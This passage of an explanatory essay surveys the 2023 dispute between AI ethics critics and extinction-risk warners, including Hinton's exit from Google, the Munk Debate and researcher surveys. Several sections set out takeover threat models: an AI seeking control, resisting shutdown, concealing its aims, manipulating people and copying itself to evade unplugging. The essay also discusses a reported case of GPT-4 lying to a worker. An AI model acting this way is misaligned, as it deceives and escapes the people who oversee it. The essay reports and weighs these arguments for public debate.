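Sharkey's position implies that precautions against an existential threat are a waste of money, because there is no such threat. If, as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue, there may be one but the people who control AI are the more pressing danger, some precautions make sense as long as they don't give those people more power. Proof that the risk was real would therefore refute Sharkey but not most of their argument. The ten academics in the Science Media Centre's collection were just as divided. Only Sharkey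 and Aitken rejected the danger outright, while Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London said that the risk of extinction should be discussed and mitigated, but that human misuse of AI should take priority. Even Schneier, who had signed the statement, agreed with Lazar and his co-authors that the more urgent harms deserved more weight.

### Hanna and Bender in Scientific American

In August Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued against the warnings at greater length, and *Scientific American* later printed a revised version as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They called the idea of extinction a fantasy and opened with wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, all harms from products already on the market. They also listed discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care; hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English;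 and wage theft through management software.

Much of Hanna and Bender's list has nothing to do with chatbots. They complained that "AI" can mean a field of research, a set of techniques or a sales pitch, yet their own list covers very different products. But that breadth also helps their case, because rules written for the most powerful future language models would do nothing for someone the police had arrested because of a faulty face match.

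They then compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions with stock phrases, and argued that people phrase their prompts as questions and choose to read the output as answers. They repeated the parrots paper's warning that people trust fluent text too readily, and added that the more such text there is, the harder it is to find trustworthy sources. Meanwhile, companies were offering these systems as a remedy for shortages of teachers, affordable health care and legal aid.

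Hanna and Bender shared the March statement's concern for unpaid artists and traumatised data workers. They added that employers were laying people off from stable jobs and rehiring them at lower pay to correct AI output. They linked this to that year's Hollywood strikes, in which actors and writers fought studios that wanted to buy permanent rights to an actor's digital likeness for a day's wage.

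The ethics researchers' most distinctive charge was that too much AI research came from companies or from academics with heavy industry funding, and that many of the papers were "junk science" that outsiders could not reproduce. One of their examples was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers reported signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another was OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. OpenAI would not describe that data, so nobody outside the company could check the claim.

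That criticism of OpenAI is hard to fault. Hanna and Bender's next claim, that "AI doomers" rely on such papers, is less convincing. As Torres notes, Bostrom had already made the case for extinction by AI in 2014, years before GPT-4. Discarding every corporate paper on GPT-4 would weaken the claim that dangerous systems are close, but it would not address Bostrom's argument.

Hanna and Bender urged policymakers to rely instead on scholars and activists who practise peer review and study what automated systems do to people, including how they disempower the poor and intensify the policing of Black and Indigenous families. They explicitly counted social science and theory as part of this research. The standard is sensible for harms that have already happened. But if applied strictly to extinction, it would rule out the warnings before anyone considered the arguments for them, since nobody can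 collect data on an extinction.

### The Nature editorial

The editors of Nature, a leading scientific journal, took the critics' side in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete for it. This competition suits technology firms, they wrote, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also warned that an arms race in military AI was already raising the risk of a catastrophic war. The editors called talk of existential risk "fearmongering", a label the philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, considered reckless given how much was at stake.

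The editors thought the warnings helped the companies because fear of AI would lead to too little regulation, while Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in their essay that it would lead to regulation that protects the firms already ahead. Both could happen, in different countries or at different times, but evidence that one had happened would not show that the other had.

The editors' second reason was that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, told them that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". The signers were more varied than that suggests. The Center for AI Safety listed philosophers, ethicists, lawyers, economists and physicists in its press release, along with specialists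 in pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate. Still, these were all experts, and the center did not mention any data labellers, migrants or artists.

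## The criticism of Geoffrey Hinton after he left Google

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to accuse of advertising AI than the executives who signed the extinction statement, because he had just given up his job at Google, one of the companies building it. Some ethics researchers criticised him anyway, and more personally. They had raised concerns while working at Google and had lost their jobs, and they said he had done nothing to support them.

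### What Hinton said on leaving

Hinton was 75 and had been at Google since 2013, when it paid $44 million for a company he had started with two of his students. According to *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing it. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

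Hinton had not fallen out with Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes him as saying that the company had "acted very responsibly" and that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about its business. In a PBS interview that Bennett and Cuevas published on 5 May, he said that Google had never stopped him from speaking, but that people who work for a company "tend to self-censor".

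Hinton had changed his estimate of how soon machines would surpass people. In *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen quotes him telling *The New York Times* that he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In March he had told CBS that until recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but that it now might be 20 years or less away. By May, Fortune reported, he thought the models were already "very close" to human intelligence.

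Hinton explained the change to PBS by comparing the number of connections in a brain and in a large model. A brain has about 100 trillion and the model had only about a trillion, yet the model could learn far more than any one person knows. He took this as a sign that the model had a better way of learning. This is not a strong argument by itself, because a model also reads vastly more than any person could.

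Hinton then described how a more intelligent machine might become dangerous. An AI with a goal will set subgoals, much as a traveller going to the airport first looks for a taxi. More control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so the AI might seek control even if nobody asked it to. It would have learned about manipulation from Machiavelli and every novel ever written, and could persuade people to hand over power without their noticing.

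Hinton had no solution. He had not signed the pause letter because he thought China would carry on if America stopped, and he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune. But he thought companies shouldn't scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it", which is close to what the letter's signatories wanted. He proposed on PBS that about as much be spent on controlling AI and limiting its side effects as on making it more powerful.

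### The exchange on CNN

On 2 May the CNN presenter Jake Tapper said that Google had forced Gebru out for voicing "his concerns", and asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers more (CNN, 2023). Hinton pointed out that Gebru is a woman, then said that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine" and that it was easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first". He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

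Hinton never said whether he wished he had done more. Tapper had asked about loyalty to colleagues, and Hinton answered by ranking dangers, which probably made the remark more offensive than it would have been in a discussion of risk. Korn's written story about the interview for CNN, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, leaves out the exchange about Gebru.

### His silence at Google

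The next day, Margaret Mitchell told the Associated Press, in a story that Fortune ran, that she was upset with Hinton for not speaking out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure.

Meredith Whittaker was harsher, calling his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had started organising Google's staff in 2017 against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She says Google later pushed her out, while the company says she chose to go. She hardly knew Hinton, but she had not seen him at any of the rallies, and he had not publicly supported the staff when Google hired what she called a union-busting firm.

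For most of his decade at Google, Hinton could not have warned about an AI takeover, because he didn't yet think it was near. But Mitchell also asked why he had said nothing about discrimination or the treatment of his colleagues, and his change of mind about machine intelligence doesn't explain that silence.

In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (August 2023), Hinton said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. This is a fair reason for not taking her side in December 2020, when her account and Google's differed on basic facts.

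Hinton's explanation is a weaker reason for saying nothing at all. According to Fortune's report that month, the open letter supporting Gebru called on Google to explain how it decided to reject her paper and to commit to academic freedom. Hinton could have backed both demands without deciding whose account was right. Even Jeff Dean, who had given the company's version, apologised in 2021 for how Google had handled her exit. Hinton's explanation also doesn't cover Mitchell's firing or the Maven campaign.

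He was more outspoken about OpenAI. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 but he was back within days, which led many people to compare his treatment with Gebru's, according to Black Enterprise's *‘What If Sam Altman Was A Black Woman’ Debate About Bias*. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics in October 2024 and promptly said he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman, according to Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton*. ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* reports that, when asked to elaborate, Hinton said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". OpenAI responded that it was proud of delivering the safest AI systems.

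So Hinton was willing to take sides in a disputed firing when it concerned the danger he cared about. The two cases differ somewhat, since he knew the student well and by 2024 no longer had an employer that his comments could embarrass.

Whittaker's best argument was that warnings only work if the people who give them are safe, so anyone who keeps quiet while a company punishes its critics is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. People who fear an AI takeover have as much reason as anyone to care whether critics are safe, because employees of the company that built a dangerous system would probably be the first to notice the danger. Hinton's admission that employees censor themselves supports her point.

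She also disputed his remark about leaving first. She said it was right "if personal ease is your metric", but that staff have more power when they refuse together to do the work. Maven is good evidence for this, since Google chose not to renew the contract after hundreds of employees signed a letter against it and several resigned. But Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that staff had little leverage when Google made a new AI deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Leaving first did get Hinton a hearing, though very few employees could achieve that by resigning. Within days of leaving, he said that the White House and Elon Musk had asked for his advice, according to Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*.

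The complaints about Hinton's conduct are not evidence about whether AI might take over. Yoshua Bengio had never taken a job at a technology giant, and had spent years warning about biased data, automated weapons and disruption to jobs. He told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. The complaints don't apply to Bengio, and the warning is no more or less true when he gives it. Hinton's record matters more to people who believed the warning because it came from him.

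### Whose warnings people heard

In a thread that Thalen quotes, Whittaker tweeted that she was "not arguing w the fact that AI poses risks" but was annoyed by "the pattern". Women, including Gebru, Mitchell and herself, had raised the alarm years earlier, and their employers had retaliated. She told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete concerns had generally come from women, particularly Black women and women of colour, but that people took the danger seriously once they were "hearing it from the father".

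Google treated Hinton and Gebru differently. When Hinton left, Dean praised his "foundational breakthroughs" and thanked him for a decade of contributions. After her exit, Gebru spent months hiring lawyers and fending off stalkers, and lost weight from the stress, according to Rolling Stone India. Two weeks after losing her job, she told MIT Technology Review that she was worried about the risks her team and supporters were taking.

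The public's attention to Hinton is harder to explain. One Twitter user whom Thalen quotes thought he was raising "the very same" concerns that Google had silenced Gebru's team over. The concerns overlapped only in part. Hinton did worry that fake material would leave people unable to tell what was true, and the parrots paper had warned about synthetic text. But Gebru and her co-authors had not warned that machines might take over. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had done so for years without getting the hearing Hinton got, so being a man cannot alone explain why people listened to him.

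Timing also helped Hinton get attention. Few people outside the field had used a language model when Google and Gebru fell out in 2020. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office until February 2023, told the Associated Press that "the chatbot moment" had made AI a national conversation that reached beyond experts. Hinton, a Turing Award winner, left Google five months after ChatGPT came out and would probably have made headlines whatever his race or sex.

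But race and sex also affect who becomes famous in a field. Gebru remembered seeing four or five Black people at conferences of five to seven thousand. In 2020, Black employees made up 3.4% of Google's American staff. When Joy Buolamwini began the research that led to Gender Shades, people kept asking her why she was focusing on Black women, although she was studying men and women of all skin tones. With so few Black women in the field, none was likely to have Hinton's seniority by 2023. Whittaker is probably right that this affected whose warnings people heard, though a week of news coverage of Hinton can't show how much.

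The women did receive some public and government attention. Thousands had signed the petition for Gebru. In the summer of 2023, Buolamwini joined a closed-door meeting with President Biden and raised the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. That August, Rumman Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, helped run a White House-backed event at which thousands of people tested eight companies' chatbots.

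Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone that the people who fear extinction are mostly wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. A person's background might explain why they worry about one danger and not another, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is. Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss a Black researcher's warnings about discrimination.

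She also complained that the people building AI present themselves as the only ones able to prevent the disaster. Hinton had said something close to this on CNN, when Tapper asked whether technology companies were too invested to be part of the solution. He answered that they were "the people most likely" to see how to keep AI under control.

### Existential for whom

Mitchell said it was "a privilege" to be able to jump past discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography, and accused Hinton of "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute raised a similar concern in The Christian Science Monitor without attacking Hinton. She said that the harms of current systems fall unevenly, so people should ask whose needs come first when they talk about risk.

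On PBS, Hinton had begun with other risks: fake news, polarisation and the danger that automation would help only the rich. He mentioned bias and discrimination briefly, as risks that many other people talked about. When Bennett asked whether his warning distracted from such problems, he replied, "I don't want to distract from those," and said he only wanted to raise another one.

Hinton also concentrated on takeover because he hoped China and the United States might cooperate to prevent it, as they had over nuclear war, since it would threaten them both. He thought countries would find it hard to agree on election manipulation or robot soldiers. Mitchell was right about his emphasis, but he didn't deny the harms she listed.

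Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone could say the harms now falling on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential. She heard this as "Those aren't existential to me", said by a rich investor in AI startups who feared that men like him would lose their power. Hinton had invested in at least one AI company, Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, disagreed with Hinton and told the Associated Press that fears of an existential threat from AI were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do.

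Hinton and Whittaker used "existential" in different senses. He meant a threat to humanity's existence, while she meant one to the lives of particular people. Rolling Stone has examples of the second kind. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant because of a false facial recognition match, and held her for 11 hours. In Los Angeles, an older Black woman could not get housing because of her score on a "vulnerability index", and got a review only by cornering a city official at a public event. Harms like these can ruin or even end a life, but they don't threaten the species, so Hinton's remark was correct in his own sense. It was also careless, because he was answering a question about Gebru's firing and sounded as if he meant that her concerns weren't very serious.

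Whittaker's account of his motives is less convincing. If machines took over and killed people, they would not stop at rich men.

When Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by the comparison, Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". The magazine summed this up as more concern for "his hypothetical than the present reality", which leaves out the second half of his answer. Still, Hinton was comparing a possible future harm with a present one, and he didn't say how likely he thought the future one was, which makes it hard to judge whether it is the more serious threat. Even if it is, governments would still need to know how much their money could reduce each threat.

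Two of Whittaker's arguments bear on whether the warning is true. She saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and she said people could always unplug the servers. The first doesn't refute the warning, since a system can pursue goals and subgoals without feeling anything, and Hinton had asked Bennett not to confuse the two issues. The second is a better objection. Hinton argued that a machine much smarter than people would talk them out of unplugging it. He told a conference at MIT that even if such machines can't pull levers, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". This was a prediction about systems nobody had built by 2023, and he supported it mainly with the general observation that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

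Neither Hinton nor Gebru has changed position much since. Hinton addressed a briefing for American senators in September 2026 and was still warning that AI might develop subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A few days later, Gebru, who had recently won a Right Livelihood Award, told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk were overblown, and that Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei were marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026).

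## The case for the warnings and the charge that critics dismissed it

Hinton gave a short version on television of an argument that philosophers and computer scientists had been developing since at least 2008. The safety researchers behind the two statements had some form of this argument in mind, and they complained that critics attacked the signers' motives without saying which part of it was wrong.

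### The argument in five steps

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives a compact version. He is a mathematician who has worked on AI risk for more than a decade, and his case runs roughly like this:

1. People can build machines far more capable than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power. Evolution produced the human brain by a crude local search, and it would be strange if that search had found the best possible design.
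2. Such machines may come soon. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast put them about thirty years away, but by 2024 many people in and around the leading laboratories expected them within ten. Once AI can do AI research as well as people can, progress could become much faster still.
3. A very capable machine can have almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Very few possible goals include concern for human welfare, so careless developers may end up with a machine that has none.
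4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist shutdown, gather resources, improve itself and stop people from changing the goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
5. A machine like this would also have a reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to win. People could then lose control for good, and might not survive what the machine did next.

None of this requires robots if, as Hinton had argued, a machine can get people to act for it.

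The first step is hard to reject for anyone who thinks that intelligence is a kind of information processing. The third, the orthogonality thesis, is only that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the argument also depends on the claim that nobody knows how to give a machine the goal they intend. Bengio made this claim to The Hub, a Canadian news site, in June 2023, saying that what we write down for a machine never quite matches what we mean and that the mismatch can grow. Häggström adds that no laboratory had presented a convincing plan for solving this.

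The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon disputed the third step, arguing that a machine intelligent enough to take over would also be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could understand everything about people without sharing their values.

People warning of extinction also described disasters in which no machine rebels. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts malicious use first among its four sources of catastrophe. Tegmark told The Hub that the most obvious route to disaster was competition, which people rarely discussed. He said companies that kept human managers would lose to companies that didn't, and the same would go for armies and governments, until people were neither in control nor needed. This version of the argument doesn't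 depend on the third or fourth step, and it is fairly close to what many ethics researchers say about companies handing decisions to machines for profit.

### Big bang, low bar

The five steps explain how a loss of control is possible, but not how likely it is. Price, the philosopher who criticised *Nature*'s editorial, argues that the possibility is enough to justify attention. His principle, which he calls "big bang, low bar", is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

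Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its seals had warned against launching after a freezing night, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed to keep the chance of catastrophe to one in 100,000, while engineers there put the real chance at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept.

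Expected deaths show why he wants such a low limit. A launch with a one-in-100 chance of killing the seven people aboard carries 0.07 expected deaths. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people carries 800. Although the second disaster is 100,000 times less likely, it is more than 10,000 times worse by this measure.

Price argued that people who want the danger investigated have to show only that it isn't negligible, while those who want to set it aside have to be almost certain they are right. He said *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain when scientists like Stuart Russell disagreed, yet they called the warnings "fearmongering" and questioned the motives behind them. In his view, organisations that handle risk well filter out attacks on whoever raises the alarm, unless the attacks bear on that person's credibility.

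An obvious worry is that anyone could then block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on experts, and that the experts' probabilities for an AI disaster were far from tiny. This is a fair answer, but it means that the argument depends mainly on the experts' estimates rather than on the principle.

Price's principle also applies to the war that *Nature*'s editors feared from an AI arms race. Such a war would be a catastrophe too, so he should have given their worry more consideration.

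### Who dismissed whom

Häggström found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected to find them on both sides when he began his essay. He also wrote that critics rarely explained what was wrong with the argument for extinction risk, and that when they did, their objections tended to "disintegrate upon closer inspection". Tegmark had made a similar complaint to The Hub, calling the reaction "denialism" and comparing it to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people shrug off an approaching comet.

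Häggström seems to be right about the calls for silence. *Nature*'s headline began "Stop talking about". The nearest things he could find on the safety side were Hinton's ranking of takeover above discrimination and a 2020 tweet in which Yudkowsky mocked somebody in "AI ethics" for being "Terribly Concerned". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton without his last fourteen words, which were about confronting bias urgently.

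Others who warned of extinction explicitly wanted work on both present harms and future risks. Hendrycks told Popular Science that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and that it would "also be reckless to ignore them". Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that people should talk about present harms too. They also pointed out that most of the signers were academics who did not work for industry.

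But people can dismiss a subject without telling anyone to stop talking about it. Hendrycks gave up nothing by saying that both kinds of harm mattered, and the pause letter had left out discrimination. When a famous scientist ranks one danger above another, he affects what people worry about, even if he is polite about the second. And by the summer of 2023, the people giving the warnings had been heard in the White House and Downing Street, so they had little reason to ask anyone else to be quiet.

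Häggström's other charge, that critics don't answer the argument, fits some of them well. Hanna and Bender called extinction a fantasy without addressing the argument for it. Meredith Whittaker told *The Atlantic* that it was a "ghost story", although elsewhere she did give reasons, including that people could unplug the servers. The charge doesn't fit Lazar and colleagues, who accepted that a future AI might go rogue and argued about how urgent that was, or Müller and Cannon, who published their objection in a philosophy journal. Häggström takes his example of a typical weak reply from his own panel debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum in October 2023, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

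He then suggests why critics persist, in what he admits is the most speculative part of the essay. Some may have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they came to believe safety research was silly. Others see society mainly as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and may struggle to make sense of a danger that kills everyone. This is the kind of argument about motives that Price objected to in *Nature*. A simpler explanation, which requires no guesses about psychology, is that many critics thought the people making an extraordinary claim had to prove it. Price thinks they had the burden of proof backwards, which is a disagreement about evidence.

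### Human failings as the real danger

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found hardly any academic work that made the critics' case rigorously, so they took arguments from interviews, blogs and opinion pieces and rebuilt them as premises and conclusions. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. His affiliation is a good reason to check whether they gave the critics a strong enough case, though it doesn't make their reasoning wrong. They judged the distraction argument largely unsupported and also examined two replies to the warning itself.

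According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed, malice or bad regulation. If so, we can reduce the threat by reducing those failings, which we already have plenty of other reasons to do. There would then be little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues found parts of this argument in several of the academics' comments on the extinction statement, including Carissa Véliz's and Maria Liakata's.

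They doubt the first premise. Scientists who work separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous once somebody combines their results. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing, but by that standard every accident with any technology comes down to human failings, and nobody can act on the advice to reduce them. To make the advice useful, we would have to know which failings matter most for AI, and finding out might mean studying the takeover scenarios after all.

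Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about AI that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong. And if a superintelligence threatened humanity, we would probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

These objections work against the conclusion as Swoboda and colleagues wrote it, but few critics drew that conclusion. Liakata and Lazar, for example, had both also wanted some work on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues say they aren't attributing the full argument to anyone. Still, the more modest version is better, and they largely accept it. Audits, liability and limits on reckless companies would reduce several dangers at once, including some that safety researchers fear.

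### Chances to intervene

The second reply is that a machine could destroy humanity only after people had missed many chances to stop it. In a brief version of this argument, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote "don't build one" in response to the worry about a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors, argued at greater length that an AI would need people to supply its electricity, make its chips and build its data centres. It would therefore have as much reason to preserve us as we have to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. According to the essay, an AI could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off, and people could change their minds at many points before it arrived. They could also refuse to give an AI control of weapons. Eric Schmidt, then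 chairman of Google's parent company, raised a last safeguard in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think people would have little chance of stopping a superintelligent machine once it existed. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage.

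They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build it at all. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then all agree to stop. New models often have abilities their developers didn't predict, and competition rewards whoever plays down the risk. No laboratory joined the proposed pause in 2023.

Their claim about the plug is true almost by definition, because they define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including planning and deception. But little follows from this about the machines that would come before it. If abilities grow gradually, a weaker system might try to evade control and fail, which would give people a warning. If they grow suddenly, perhaps because AI has taken over AI research, there may be no warning. So how much the later chances are worth depends on the speed of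 progress and on how AI systems behave under supervision, which researchers understand much better now than they did in 2023.

The two replies are also hard to reconcile. Richards and his co-authors rely on people to choose well each time they have the chance, but anyone who thinks human failings are the real danger has reason to expect people to choose badly. The laboratories' refusal to pause supports the more pessimistic view.

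### The Munk Debate

The two sides debated the question publicly in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell whom Google fired), spoke against it. LeCun was not an ethics researcher, and Häggström counts him among the accelerationists, who fear that too much caution will hold AI back. All four explained their positions to The Hub beforehand.

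LeCun compared AI to the jet engine. Nobody could have made jet engines safe in 1930, he said, because nobody had invented them yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He expected engineers to build smarter machines step by step, testing each in isolation. He also thought the wish to dominate came from evolution, not intelligence. Orangutans don't have it, he argued, and engineers would have no reason to build it in. If a safe design proved impossible, he said, people would not build the machine, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

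The point about orangutans is a good answer to anyone who imagines a machine with a lust for power, but it doesn't address the fourth step of the argument. Bengio told The Hub that survival is useful for almost any goal, because "you need to survive" to achieve it. A machine might therefore try to control people without any instinct to dominate them.

LeCun also conceded that the language models of the day were "intrinsically unsafe", and predicted that better designs would replace them within five years. Three and a half years later, companies are still building their leading products on such models. LeCun had a safer design in mind, but said that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works".

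Melanie Mitchell argued that AI systems were tools with no desires of their own. She thought people projected intentions onto them because they produced fluent language, and that press reports made this worse. *The New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out machines, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell found that GPT-4 could not access the web, and that a human tester had suggested using a worker and typed everything in. She considered malicious use the only plausible route to extinction, and expected society's many layers of protection to stop it.

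Her correction removes vivid evidence that warners often cited, but their argument did not need it. Bengio agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. He was worried about its successors, and said he would be worried even if they were twenty years away, given how little people had done about climate change in several decades. Mitchell thought AI would not become autonomous enough to be dangerous in the near future, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

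von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, who openly sided with the warners, collected the probabilities that came up. LeCun thought AI was about as likely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell thought the risk negligible, and Tegmark thought it was above 10%. Von Wendt had first credited Bengio with an estimate of 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to explain that this was the chance of superhuman AI, not of extinction, and that it came from a show of hands at a workshop.

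A risk of one in 100 million would meet even Price's aviation standard, but LeCun could hardly be that confident about a design nobody had tested.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it, and the organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because opinion had shifted towards their side. The result means very little, because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Von Wendt did not know how many people had replied. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net shift of three points doesn't show that, because people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat, but the votes of people who attend a debate on AI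 don't show what the general public thinks.

### The 5 percent figure

People who warned of extinction often cited AI Impacts' survey *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* to support their case. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" effect in the long run, with human extinction as the example. Answers varied widely, with 48% of respondents giving at least 10% and a quarter giving zero.

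AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and again found a median of 5% on most versions of the question. This time several versions asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, but headlines often misreported the figure as a 5% chance of everyone dying. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

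Critics attacked the AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, had declined to take part because respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't include any explanation of how AI would kill anyone. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. Others noted that organisations linked to effective altruism had helped fund AI Impacts.

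Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied to many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers she contacted took part. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts randomly assigned different versions of the extinction questions, so each version went to only some respondents, but nearly everyone answered at least one. Among respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of such machines, the median was also 5%.

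That last result is good evidence that worried researchers did not distort the figure by replying more often. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a more extreme case, in which concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. The 40% who gave a chance of at least 10% would then represent about 18% of the field, which is still a lot of people.

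But the same result makes the number less useful as an estimate of the danger. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be little more than what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done careful risk analysis, and Grace herself says the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable. She thinks they matter mainly because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the survey does disprove it.

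People who have thought about the question for years don't agree either. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton estimated 10% to 20%, with no ten-year limit. Even the lower end of Hinton's range is ten million times the figure Tegmark gave for LeCun's asteroid.

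## Calls to take both kinds of harm seriously

Experts disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, and nobody was going to settle the question soon. Some people in 2023 thought governments could act anyway, and wanted work on present harms and possible catastrophes to go on together. They gave different reasons, and some clearly preferred one camp.

Four years before the dispute, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to treat problems such as privacy and biased algorithms as disconnected from the risks of superhuman AI. By the summer of 2023, it was harder to persuade people of this because many of those involved distrusted each other.

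### A truce through risk management

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggested that both camps borrow a method from business. A chemical company may face both a toxic spill in the near future and a slow threat to its whole business because it burns so much carbon. If two executives each raise one of these risks at a meeting, a competent management team plans for both.

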